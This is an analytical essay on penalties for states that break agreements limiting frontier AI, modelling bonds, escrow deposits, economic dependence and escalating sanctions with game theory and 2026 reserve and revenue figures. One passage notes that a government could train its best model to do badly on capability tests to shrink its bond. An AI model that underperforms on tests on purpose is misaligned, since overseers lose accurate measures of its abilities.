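# Penalties that grow with AI stakes: bonds, escrow, economic dependence and automatic sanctions in agreements between rival states

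## Why a fixed penalty can stop working as AI improves

In an agreement to limit AI development, rival states promise not to build AI systems beyond some ceiling, usually until they know how to do so safely. Like an arms control treaty, the agreement needs a penalty for any state that breaks it, and the usual candidates are lost reputation, diplomatic pressure and trade sanctions. But the value of AI may rise while the agreement is in force, so a government may gain far more by breaking the limits in the fifth year than in the first. A fixed penalty that was large enough to deter a violation in the first year may be smaller than the gain by the fifth.

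A penalty can grow with the gain from cheating in at least four ways: through bonds that the parties post, assets that a third party holds in escrow, economic dependence, and sanctions that escalate automatically. No known AI agreement between states uses such a bond, so most of the evidence comes from game theory, laboratory experiments and treaties on other subjects.

### Talks between the United States and China

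The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have talked about AI but have not agreed to limit it. Their officials held a first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue under the next US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

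Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a new AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next round is due in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs.

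Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general and says Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military pledge will work. None of the outcomes in these accounts caps AI development or attaches a bond or an automatic penalty to a breach. The two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit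 in Miami.

### What defection would look like

Detailed agreements to limit AI so far exist only as researchers' drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computation anyone may use to train an AI model. This computation is measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public when the paper was written, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have exceeded the ceiling. To enforce the limits, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how the chips are used.

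Defection means breaking such limits, openly or in secret. A government might hide a training run by keeping several thousand chips off the register and running them in an undeclared building, or by misreporting what a declared data centre is doing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a state could hide a project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks), because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers. That seems right for a large project that lasts years. But a defector may not need years, and a penalty imposed after the run has finished is too late to stop it.

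Open defection would probably mean withdrawing from the agreement. Many treaties let a party leave after a period of notice, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for an AI agreement, roughly as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. A state that gives notice, waits and then trains a larger model has broken no rule, but its rival faces the same model that a cheat would have built. If a state could leave without losing its pledge, meaning whatever asset it has put at risk as security for its compliance, a sensible government would withdraw rather than cheat. The drafters of a penalty therefore have to decide whether a party that leaves forfeits its pledge.

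### How the threat of ending cooperation deters cheating

The standard model of this situation is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both comply than if both defect. The invented numbers below stand for what each state gets in one year.

| | State B complies | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| State A complies | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
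| State A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by defecting. A's temptation, the gain from defecting now before any penalty, is therefore 2. If B defects, A still does better to defect, because it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by complying. If the states played only once, both would defect and get 1 each.

But an agreement runs for many years, which changes the calculation. If each state complies until it sees the other breach, and then stops complying for good, a defector collects 5 in the year of the breach but only 1 in every later year, when it could have had 3 by complying. The breach therefore gains it 2 once, then loses it 2 every year afterward.

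Whether that future loss outweighs the immediate gain depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight a government gives today to a payoff one year away. With δ = 0.8, a benefit of 10 counts as 8 now if it arrives next year and 6.4 if it arrives in two years. The loss of 2 a year then adds up to 2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …), or 2δ/(1 − δ) = 8. This exceeds the immediate gain of 2, so the parties comply without any bond or sanction. With these payoffs, the threat works whenever δ is at least 0.5. It fails if a government cares little about the future or doubts that the agreement will last, because such doubt also lowers the weight it gives to later years.

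Katzke and Futerman model the race to superintelligence as a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather comply as long as the other does, because racing risks war, loss of control of the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if the chance of China building one fell below 10%, which a penalty for defection could achieve.

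A penalty needs to do less in a trust dilemma, because it only has to reassure each side that the other will cooperate. I would not want a design to depend on this, because a government that feels sure it can control its own AI system and win is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What happens when the temptation grows

Now suppose the temptation doubles each year, from 2 to 4, 8 and then 16, while everything else in the example stays the same. A defector still loses 8 when cooperation ends. If it also forfeits a fixed bond of 4, the total penalty is 12. This is enough to deter defection for the first three years, but not in the fourth, when the temptation reaches 16. Quadrupling the bond to 16 would raise the penalty to 24 and deter defection for one more year, until the temptation reached 32.

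A fixed penalty can lose some of its deterrent effect well before the year in which the gain from cheating first exceeds the expected loss. If both governments can see that the agreement will collapse in year four, then in year three they have no future cooperation left to lose. The 8 that represented the value of that cooperation drops out of the calculation, leaving a bond of at most 4 to offset a temptation of 8. So the agreement fails in year three, and governments that foresee this have less reason to comply in year two. In practice nobody would know the date so exactly, and the uncertainty preserves some of the value of continued cooperation.

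The temptation to break an agreement can grow even when the agreement is meant to hold AI back, partly because a limit on computation does not limit everything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data quickly make models more capable at any given scale of training, which is partly why their draft also restricts research. A training run just over the limit would therefore produce a more capable system each year. They also warn of a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. If that happens, a short lead could be worth much more than it is today.

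A fixed penalty may also deter less as AI makes states richer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It notes that if AI brings massive economic growth, sums that look very large today may look trivial later. The same would apply to a bond of fixed size. The paper adds that an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had a great advantage, and then break its word. Compliance in the early years, when defection is worth little, is therefore weak evidence that a state will comply later.

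A state's intentions can change too. Patell and Guest point out that models of signalling usually treat a state's character as fixed, but real governments change their personnel and aims. An election's effect on the Geneva channel is a small example.

Failure is not inevitable. If the value of continued cooperation doubled each year along with the temptation to defect, the threat of ending cooperation would keep pace even without a bond. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties and expects reputation to be their main reason to comply. He notes that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, but he is uncertain whether they will. This matters because a state that AI has made largely self-sufficient would gain more by defecting and have less to lose.

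### The prize that could end the game

The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead that lets a state secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and stay ahead. The repeated game assumes that the injured party can punish in later years. A state with a decisive advantage could prevent this and perhaps recover its forfeited assets.

Whether AI could give any state such a lead is disputed. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear, since the leader would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that it is possible, but say it would take a very rapid leap in military capability and a way to undermine nuclear deterrence. Governments' beliefs about this also matter when designing a penalty, because a government that wrongly expects a decisive advantage will discount the penalty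 as heavily as one that is right.

### Four ways to make the penalty grow

A bond is a sum that a party forfeits if it defects. Only the defector loses money, and only after someone with the authority to rule on breaches has found one. If the party paid in advance, the other side can keep the deposit. If it only promised to pay, someone has to collect the money from a government that has just broken the agreement. The bond grows through top-ups, which are further deposits that fall due as the temptation to defect rises. In the example, if detection is certain, a forfeit of more than 2 would make compliance the better choice in year one, even without the threat of ending cooperation. By year four, the forfeit would have to exceed 16.

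In escrow, a third party holds the pledge and either returns it or declares it forfeit under rules set beforehand. The pledge can be money or another asset, and an asset that gains value as AI improves might need fewer top-ups. A defector loses the pledge only if the holder applies the rules, and the holder may well have to do so under heavy pressure from a powerful state that wants its property back.

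Economic dependence requires no deposit. The parties rely on each other for trade, investment or supplies, and a party that breaks the agreement loses these if its partner cuts them off. The partner must decide whether to do so after the breach, and it bears some of the losses. Cutting these links can do real harm. Wu reported that China's export controls on rare earths, imposed in response to US tariffs in 2025, reduced supplies to the United States and other countries. Dependence can also weaken over time. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence because it is building up its own chip industry.

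Automatically escalating sanctions follow a schedule that the parties agree on in advance, with harsher measures the longer a breach continues. Under a related device called snapback, suspended sanctions return unless a vote stops them. Once the breach is discovered, the defector loses markets and access to finance step by step. The sanctions can begin without a majority vote, though customs officers and banks still have to carry them out. The steps also have to come quickly. If the schedule takes a year to reach the harshest sanctions, a defector that needs four months to achieve its aim will face only the milder ones.

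## How large the penalty must be

A government considering breaking the agreement has to weigh what it would gain now against what it would probably lose later. That comparison determines the smallest bond that would deter it.

### The condition for compliance

Let G be the temptation, net of the defector's own costs. The other parties detect the breach with probability q. If they do, cooperation ends and the defector loses L, the value of the cooperation it would have had in later years. The bondholder also tries to collect the bond, which has size P, and succeeds with probability s. A defector that is caught therefore expects to lose L + s·P.

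When it decides, the government does not yet know whether it will be caught, so its expected loss is q·(L + s·P). The loss also arrives later than the gain. Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the government gives today to a loss that comes after that delay. The state then does at least as well by complying if

q·β·(L + s·P) ≥ G

and the smallest sufficient bond is P = (G/(q·β) − L)/s. If this comes out negative, the loss of cooperation is enough and no bond is needed.

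In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with certain detection and no bond, the condition reduces to β·L ≥ G, or 8 ≥ 2.

Game theorists usually work with simpler versions of this condition. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) requires that continued cooperation be worth more to each player than its best single deviation followed by permanent punishment, which accounts for L and β. In its model, every player sees every move and a neutral intermediary always applies the refund rule, so q and s are both 1. Patell and Guest simplify further in their model of a state that already has a decisive strategic advantage. An aggressive state holds back only if the gain from exploiting its lead is no larger than the penalty, which is the condition above with L at zero and the other three factors at 1. Between real governments, detection and collection are both uncertain,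 and each uncertainty increases the bond required.

The condition assumes that a defector keeps its whole gain even when caught, but inspectors who stop a training run halfway would reduce G. It also assumes that the parties never punish a complying state. If they do so by mistake with probability f, complying carries an expected loss too, and q − f replaces q. A bond therefore has no deterrent effect when f equals q.

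### A bond that doubles every year

Suppose the temptation is $50 billion in year 0 and doubles every year after that. Let the chance of detection be 0.8, the weight for delay 0.95 and the chance of collection 0.9. These numbers are invented, but the weight of 0.95 corresponds to a delay of about three months at the earlier discount factor of 0.8 a year.

Setting L at zero as well is cautious, and it fits governments that expect the agreement to collapse soon whatever they do. Salizzoni and colleagues show why a deposit still works in that situation. It is returned only if nobody deviates, so each player has something to lose even in the last round.

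Multiplying 0.8 by 0.95 by 0.9 gives 0.684, so each dollar of bond offsets about 68 cents of temptation. The bond in year 0 must be at least $73 billion, which is $50 billion divided by 0.684. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with half the chance of collection.

| Year | Temptation ($ billion) | Bond needed if s = 0.9 ($ billion) | Bond needed if s = 0.45 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
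| 0 | 50 | 73 | 146 |
| 1 | 100 | 146 | 292 |
| 2 | 200 | 292 | 585 |
| 3 | 400 | 585 | 1,170 |
| 4 | 800 | 1,170 | 2,339 |

A fixed bond of $100 billion deters defection in year 0 but fails in year 1. Quadrupling it to $400 billion delays failure by only two years, to year 3. (In the earlier example, the same increase delayed failure by one year, because most of the penalty there was lost cooperation, which a larger bond does not change.) As long as the temptation doubles annually, each doubling of the bond delays failure by one year.

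Halving the chance of collection doubles the bond, so the choice of holder matters a great deal. A deposit already paid to an independent holder might justify assuming a chance of collection near 0.9. If a state only promised to pay after a breach, and the chance that it would do so were 0.1, the year 0 bond would have to be $658 billion. The chance of detection has the same effect. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the year 0 bond from $73 billion to $292 billion. Delay matters less unless it is long. A two-year legal dispute would raise the bond to about $109 billion at the same discount factor.

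The prospect of losing future cooperation helps deter defection mostly at the beginning. If that loss would cost a defector $40 billion, the bond needed in year 0 drops from $73 billion to $29 billion, but the bond needed in year 4 drops by only 4%, from $1,170 billion to $1,125 billion.

### What a large state could pledge

A great power could afford the sums in the early years. China's foreign exchange reserves stood at $3,405 billion at the end of October, according to *10月末我国外汇储备规模为34052亿美元*, a Xinhua article on the official figures (Liu, 2026). They had changed little since the end of July, when SAFE (2026), the Chinese agency that manages the reserves, put them at $3,419 billion.

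US government debt seems a natural pledge for China, which already holds a lot of it, but its holdings are shrinking. China held $731 billion of US Treasury securities in June 2025 and $633 billion a year later, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Table 5* (2026). By the end of September 2026 the total was about $564 billion, the lowest since July 2008, according to Yicai Global's *China Cuts US Treasury Holdings in September to Lowest Level* (2026). China's true holdings may be higher, because the US data come mainly from US custodians and may not identify the real owner of securities held through accounts abroad.

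The value of US reserves depends on the price used for gold. The Federal Reserve's *International Summary Statistics* (2026) put US reserve assets at $255 billion at the end of August, with gold valued at a legal price of $42.22 an ounce, far below the market price. At market prices, the reserves were worth $1,307 billion at the end of June, according to FRED's *U.S. Assets* (2026), a series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Gold makes up more than 80% of that value, as a Federal Reserve economist noted in Kitco's *Gold never actually passed U.S. Treasuries as the world's preferred reserve asset* (2026). Foreign currency accounts for only $39 billion.

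The next table sets these holdings against the example, with a 0.9 chance of collection and no value for future cooperation.

| Asset | Value ($ billion) | Largest temptation it could deter ($ billion) | Last year it would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's foreign exchange reserves | 3,405 | 2,329 | 5 |
| China's US Treasury securities | 564 | 386 | 2 |
| US reserve assets, gold at market price | 1,307 | 894 | 4 |
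| US reserve assets without gold | 244 | 167 | 1 |
| US foreign currency | 39 | 26 | none |

No government would pledge all of this. A central bank needs reserves to pay for imports and defend its currency in a crisis, and a state that locked them away would be more exposed to economic pressure from a rival. The bond could also lose value as market prices change. US reserves lost about $150 billion in value between March and June 2026, nearly all of it because the price of gold fell, so a bond that was large enough in March could have been too small by June.

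A rich state can also raise more than its reserves. The United States can borrow in its own currency, and foreigners already hold $9.24 trillion of its Treasury securities, according to Yicai Global. Borrowing another $1.17 trillion for the year 4 deposit would add about an eighth to that. The tighter limit is probably whether Congress would agree to hand such a sum to a foreign holder. Patell and Guest raise the same problem with escrow, where the most a government would accept politically may be too little to deter.

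### Nobody can forfeit more than they have

Economists who study accident law call this the *judgment proof* problem. A party is judgment proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of damage. Such a person treats the liability as if it were $30,000, because that is the most anyone can collect. Likewise, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, since most of the possible loss would fall on other people.

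For a bond, this means that P in the condition cannot exceed the amount the state has put where the holder can seize it. An agreement might threaten a forfeit of $5 trillion, but if the holder can seize only $564 billion, the threat deters no more than a $564 billion forfeit would. With the numbers above, that is enough to deter a temptation of up to $386 billion. The temptation in year 3 is $400 billion, so the bond would fall short, and writing a larger forfeit into the treaty would not help because the holder could not seize any more.

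Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates this problem from that of the "disappearing defendant", who can pay but escapes detection. Earlier scholars had used the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters here because a larger bond can make up for poor detection only until the state has nothing more to pledge. If the chance of detection were 0.2, China's Treasury securities would deter cheating only when the temptation was $96 billion or less, which would be enough in year 0 but not in year 1. At that point, spending on inspection would deter cheating more than any increase in the nominal penalty.

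Accident law gives a more hopeful answer in one respect. Shavell compares strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any accident it causes, with negligence, under which it pays only if it took too little care. Injurers with modest assets behave better under negligence, because proper care frees them from liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. A compliance bond resembles the negligence rule, since a state that keeps to the limits gets everything back. The bond therefore has to outweigh what the defector stands to gain, but it need not cover the harm a dangerous AI system might cause others, which could be far larger.

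One of Shavell's remedies is to make other parties liable too, as employers are for their employees. Allies or large AI companies could add their own pledges to a government's, which would raise the cap on the penalty and give them a reason to restrain that government. Compulsory insurance, another of his remedies, looks less promising because secret AI development is hard to observe. Shavell shows that such insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe what the insured party does.

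Another remedy is to require minimum assets of anyone who wants to engage in a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude parties with low assets who ought to be allowed to take part. The effect would be worse in an AI agreement, because a state that cannot afford the bond stays outside the agreement and may train whatever it likes, whereas a driver who cannot afford insurance may not drive. A bond scaled to what China or the United States can pay would therefore need a different rate for smaller members.

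### How to estimate the temptation

The discussion so far has taken G as given, but in practice it is the hardest number in the condition to obtain. When L is zero, the bond is proportional to G, so any percentage error in G produces the same percentage error in the bond. If G doubles every year and the parties estimate it at half its true value, the bond they pay is only as large as the one they needed a year earlier.

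Revenue is the easiest measure to find. Anthropic, a leading US developer, reported annualized revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its rival OpenAI was nearing $70 billion in September, according to people familiar with its finances cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Together, the two companies earn about three times the example's starting figure of $50 billion.

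Their growth also suggests that doubling every year may be too low a guess. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, calculate that the combined revenue rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If the temptation tripled each year, the bond in the example would reach $658 billion in year 2 and $5.9 trillion in year 4, which is well above China's entire reserves. The pace may not last. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reports that Anthropic warned in its own filing that growth could slow sharply.

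But revenue does not measure the temptation to cheat. Much of it comes from models that companies could keep selling under an agreement, so a state would not have to cheat to get it. A secret model above the ceiling might earn nothing but give its owner a great advantage. Revenue also goes to companies rather than to the government that decides whether to cheat. And a developer that gives its models away, as DeepSeek did with R1, may earn little from a very useful system.

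Investors' valuations are at least based on expectations about the future. In *AI*, a November newsletter, Parekh (2026) put Anthropic and OpenAI at about $1.2 trillion each. If defection were worth a tenth of the two companies' combined value, deterring it would require a bond of about $350 billion. The tenth is a guess, however, and the valuations reflect expected profits for shareholders rather than the power a state could gain.

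Inspectors can measure compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI, by counting chips. Spending on compute is also evidence of what companies expect to earn from it. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. A company would be unlikely to commit that much unless it expected the capacity to earn more than it costs. But a chip count doesn't capture better algorithms, which could sharply increase the temptation to break the agreement even in a month when nobody installs new chips.

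A capability index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, would register that jump, but a treaty negotiator could not tell from the score how many billions of dollars the extra points were worth. In Parekh's comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI had the same model score, 174, although their revenues differed by about $11 billion. The tests also cover only models that somebody submits. Companies now want high scores because they attract customers, but if the bond were tied to the index, a government would want low scores and could hold back its best model or train it to do badly on the tests.

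None of these measures includes military value, which may be the largest part of the temptation. Patell and Guest list new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and influence operations among the possible uses of very powerful AI, and stress that all of them are speculative. None has a market price. Even a small chance of a very large prize can outweigh the rest of the estimate. For example, a 5% chance of an advantage worth $20 trillion adds $1 trillion to the temptation and almost $1.5 trillion to the bond. If winning also let the defector prevent collection, s would fall while G rose.

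### Why the parties would dispute the figure

Each government would want a low estimate of its own gain from cheating and a high estimate of its rival's, because the state with the higher estimate has to put up more money. Even without that incentive, honest disclosure would be awkward, because a state that admitted it could gain $400 billion by cheating would show its rival how seriously to take the danger. Explaining the military part of that figure would also reveal its plans.

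Negotiators could spend a long time just agreeing on how to define revenue. One source put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at over $40 billion in late August (You and Bye), while another reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion a month later (Mills). The gap may reflect both real growth and different ways of counting. A bond tied to OpenAI's revenue would be about 75% larger under the second figure.

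The parties could avoid annual arguments by fixing a rate of increase in advance, but then they would have to agree on a forecast. They could also calculate the bond from several measures and use the highest result. This may make the bond too large, but that seems better than making it too small as long as the holder is trustworthy, because a complying state gets the excess back, whereas a bond that is too small may fail to prevent a breach. However, the state cannot use the excess money in the meantime, and a government under pressure at home may refuse to pay it.

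The two sides may need bonds of different sizes. A leading state that could reach a dangerous AI capability within months is more tempted to cheat than one that would need years, so equal deposits could deter the follower but not the leader. The follower would probably refuse to sign unless the leader posted a larger bond, which the leader would probably call unfair.

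## When deposits are paid, topped up and returned

The bond sizes worked out so far are the amounts the holder must already have when a government decides whether to defect. No government will hand over $1,170 billion on the day it signs, and every government will eventually want its money back, so the agreement needs a timetable for payments and a rule for refunds. If either is badly designed, the holder may have too little money when a government is deciding whether to defect.

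### How refundable deposits work

Salizzoni and colleagues work out the timing in a game with a known number of periods and a neutral intermediary who holds the money. In each period the players choose their actions simultaneously, see what the others did and receive their payoffs. Each player then decides whether to pay the deposit scheduled for that period, and everyone sees who paid. After the last period the intermediary pays the refunds.

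A player that has kept to the agreed actions and paid every deposit gets its refund. The first player to deviate gets nothing, and skipping a deposit counts as a deviation. The others recover what they have paid, up to the promised refund, so nobody forfeits money because of someone else's breach. After a deviation, cooperation stops for good and nobody pays any more deposits.

A player that skips a payment keeps that sum but loses its earlier deposits and all future cooperation. As long as these are worth more than the sum, paying is in the player's own interest and nobody has to force it. A player that complies also gets the payment back, so paying costs it only the use of the money in the meantime.

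The intermediary has to observe every action and payment, keep the deposits safe, apply the refund rule the players fixed at the start, and stay solvent. Staying solvent is easy because the intermediary never owes a player more than that player paid in. Observing every action is much harder, and no inspectorate could promise it for AI training. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme still needs somebody who can make a binding commitment. The scheme moves that burden from the players to the intermediary.

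### What the deposits achieve

An agreement with a known end date tends to unravel, as the earlier example of a foreseen collapse showed. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that deposits can prevent this. If players could sustain a pattern of cooperation in an endless game by threatening to stop cooperating, with some margin to spare, then a suitable schedule of deposits will sustain the same pattern throughout a finite game that is long enough. The players are slightly worse off than in the endless game because they have to wait for their money.

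The proof relies on the fact that a stream of deposits can add up to much more than its present value. Suppose a state pays 1 each year and discounts the future by a factor of 0.8 a year. The present value of its payments can never exceed 5, however long the agreement lasts, but after 20 years the holder has 20. In most years the prospect of further cooperation is enough to keep the parties complying, so the refund is needed only near the end. An agreement of two or three periods was long enough for most of the prisoner's dilemmas that Salizzoni and colleagues took from earlier research.

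In a prisoner's dilemma with constant payoffs, the refund must be at least as large as the last period's temptation, because only the refund can deter defection in that period. Neither more patient players nor a longer agreement lowers this minimum. If the agreement in the dollar example ended in year 4, the refund would have to be at least $800 billion, and uncertain detection and collection would raise it to the $1,170 billion calculated earlier.

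### Paying late is cheaper, paying early is safer

The earlier a state pays a deposit, the longer it goes without the money. In a five-year agreement with a discount factor of 0.8, a deposit of 1 paid in the first year and returned in the fifth costs the state 0.59 in present value. Paying the same deposit in the fourth year costs 0.10. A state therefore has a reason to pay as late as it can. This assumes, as Salizzoni and colleagues do, that deposits earn no interest. If the holder invested the money and passed on the returns, the state would have less reason to delay.

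But a state can also pay too late. Suppose that, in a three-period agreement, a state gets 0.5 per period from cooperating, 1 from defecting against a cooperator and 0 from mutual defection. The temptation to defect is 0.5, so the holder needs at least 0.5 before the last period. If the state pays the full deposit at the end of period 2, the cost is only 0.08, but the scheme fails. A complying state would earn 0.5 in period 2 and immediately hand it over as the deposit. In period 3 it would receive 0.5 in income and a 0.5 refund, which together are worth 0.8 to it in period 2. If it defects in period 2 instead, it gets 1 immediately and never pays the deposit.

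Paying the whole deposit of 0.5 at the end of period 1 solves the problem and costs 0.18. The cheapest schedule that works costs 0.12, with 0.2 paid after period 1 and 0.3 after period 2. That schedule leaves the state exactly indifferent between complying and defecting in periods 2 and 3, so a small error in estimating the temptation to defect would be enough to break the agreement.

As a remedy, Salizzoni and colleagues suggest requiring that compliance be worth more than defection by a fixed margin. The larger the margin, the earlier the parties must make their deposits. They argue that early payment makes an international commitment credible, because the main danger is that a party leaves early.

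For climate treaties, *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (Hovi, Greaker and colleagues, 2012) proposed that each country pay a deposit when it ratifies and again every year until its emissions limits take effect. The holder would then have the full amount by the time the limits apply. Salizzoni and colleagues object that paying a stake in advance is the most expensive way to post collateral. For AI, the extra expense seems worth bearing because the temptation to break an agreement is so uncertain and underestimating it could be disastrous.

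Paying early raises the problem of who pays first. In *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009), every player must pay a deposit before anyone contributes to a shared project. If one refuses, the others get their deposits back and the game continues without the scheme. The United States and China could use the same rule for their opening deposits, so that neither risks being the only one with money at stake.

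### What happens when the stakes keep growing

The theorem requires the gain from deviating to stay below a fixed ceiling throughout the game, though payoffs may change from one period to the next. Salizzoni and colleagues extend their argument to a shared fishery, where the gain from overfishing rises with the number of fish but is limited because the water can support only so many. The condition matters for AI agreements because nobody knows of a similar limit on the gain from breaking one.

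If the temptation to break the agreement has no ceiling, making the agreement longer may not help. Equal yearly deposits add the same amount to the total each year, so a temptation that doubles every year will eventually exceed it. The deposits have to grow too, and the states need a way to fund them.

In the version of the model used to find the cheapest schedule, a player's deposit in each period can't exceed what it earns by cooperating in that period. The following example applies the paper's conditions but is not in the paper. As before, a state earns half as much by cooperating as by defecting, and nothing if both defect. A deposit made at the end of the last period is too late to influence what a state does in that period, so the earlier deposits must be large enough to offset the gain from defecting then.

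If payoffs stay constant over three periods, a state can fund a large enough deposit from its gains from cooperation. It can deposit 0.5 after each of the first two periods, for a total of 1, which exceeds the temptation of 0.5 in the last period. If all payoffs double each period, cooperation pays 0.5, then 1, then 2. The state can then deposit at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 before the last period, which is less than that period's temptation of 2.

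| Periods in the agreement | Last temptation, constant payoffs | Largest possible deposits before it | Last temptation, doubling payoffs | Largest possible deposits before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 256 | 255.5 |

With doubling payoffs, the deposits fall short by 0.5 at every horizon, which is small relative to the payoffs by period 10. To keep the shortfall that small, the state must deposit everything it earns from cooperating, in every period until the agreement ends, and few governments would accept that.

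The outcome also depends heavily on how fast payoffs grow. If they grew by 50% each period, the deposits could cover the last temptation in any agreement of three or more periods. If they tripled, as AI companies' revenue did in 2024, the deposits would always cover less than half of it. A state could keep up with doubling payoffs if cooperation yielded two-thirds as much as defection, because it would have more income to deposit and less reason to cheat. Sharing the benefits of permitted AI widely would therefore make an agreement's bond easier to fund.

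A state can get around the cap by pledging wealth it already has. Salizzoni and colleagues drop the cap in one of their examples, and note that a looser cap allows later, cheaper deposits and shorter agreements. In the doubling example, existing wealth of 0.5 would close the gap if the state also deposited all its income. If it deposited no income, it would need wealth of 2 for a three-period agreement and 256 for a ten-period one, with the amount doubling each additional period. Existing wealth can therefore secure an agreement with a fixed end date a few years away, but not one of indefinite length while the temptation keeps doubling.

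### A state about to defect will not pay the next top-up

A government that has decided to defect next month has no reason to pay this month's top-up, since it expects to lose the money. A government's incentive to pay comes from the money it has already deposited and the value of continued cooperation. Each top-up therefore has to be paid before the temptation it is meant to offset arises.

In the dollar example, the bond had to be $73 billion in year 0 and $146 billion in year 1. If top-ups are due once a year, a deposit of $73 billion becomes too small almost immediately and is half the required size just before the next payment. To stay covered all year, the state would have to start with $146 billion. More frequent top-ups would reduce the first deposit, to about $87 billion if quarterly and about $77 billion if monthly.

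A grace period for late payment adds to the lead time. If a state pays quarterly and has a month to make up a missed payment, its deposit must cover the temptation to break the agreement four months ahead, or about $92 billion. A long grace period therefore requires a larger deposit, even from states that always pay on time.

Deposits are easiest to keep large enough when the temptation to cheat grows steadily. A sudden algorithmic advance could triple that temptation within weeks, and if the deposit is then too small, the state that made the advance will refuse to pay more. Computer networks whose operators pay independent providers to run equipment, and require them to post collateral, face a similar problem. Using a model of these networks, Qazi (2026) shows in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* that the penalty has to be large enough for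 the worst combination of circumstances and cheating method, because a provider may cheat on a day when cheating is unusually profitable, even if honesty is more profitable on average. By the same logic, a top-up should cover the highest temptation that could plausibly arise before the next payment, rather than the expected one.

The climate proposals avoid refused top-ups by collecting all the money before the limits apply. *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?* (Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre, 2013) describes a scheme in which a country that misses a payment during the preparation stage loses some or all of what it has already paid. An AI agreement could do the same, but each government would have to deposit enough in advance to outweigh what it could gain by cheating in the final year. In the doubling example, that is $1,170 billion if the agreement ends in year 4. Both states could also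 race during the preparation stage, when no limits would apply. AI limits probably cannot wait a few years for deposits to build up, as emissions targets can.

Gerber and Wichardt (2013), in *On the Private Provision of Intertemporal Public Goods with Stock Effects*, acknowledge that their original scheme may require prohibitively large deposits when contributions stretch over time, and propose a modified version that needs only relatively small ones. This result may not carry over to AI, because their players have to keep contributing to a common good, while parties to an AI agreement have to keep refraining from something that becomes more valuable each year.

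### How to set the size of each top-up

The simplest rule is a schedule that the parties fix when they sign, such as a deposit that doubles every year. Nobody can argue about whether a payment was short, but the forecast behind the schedule may be wrong. If the deposit doubles each year but the temptation triples, a deposit that matched the temptation in year 0 covers two-thirds of it in year 1 and less than half in year 2.

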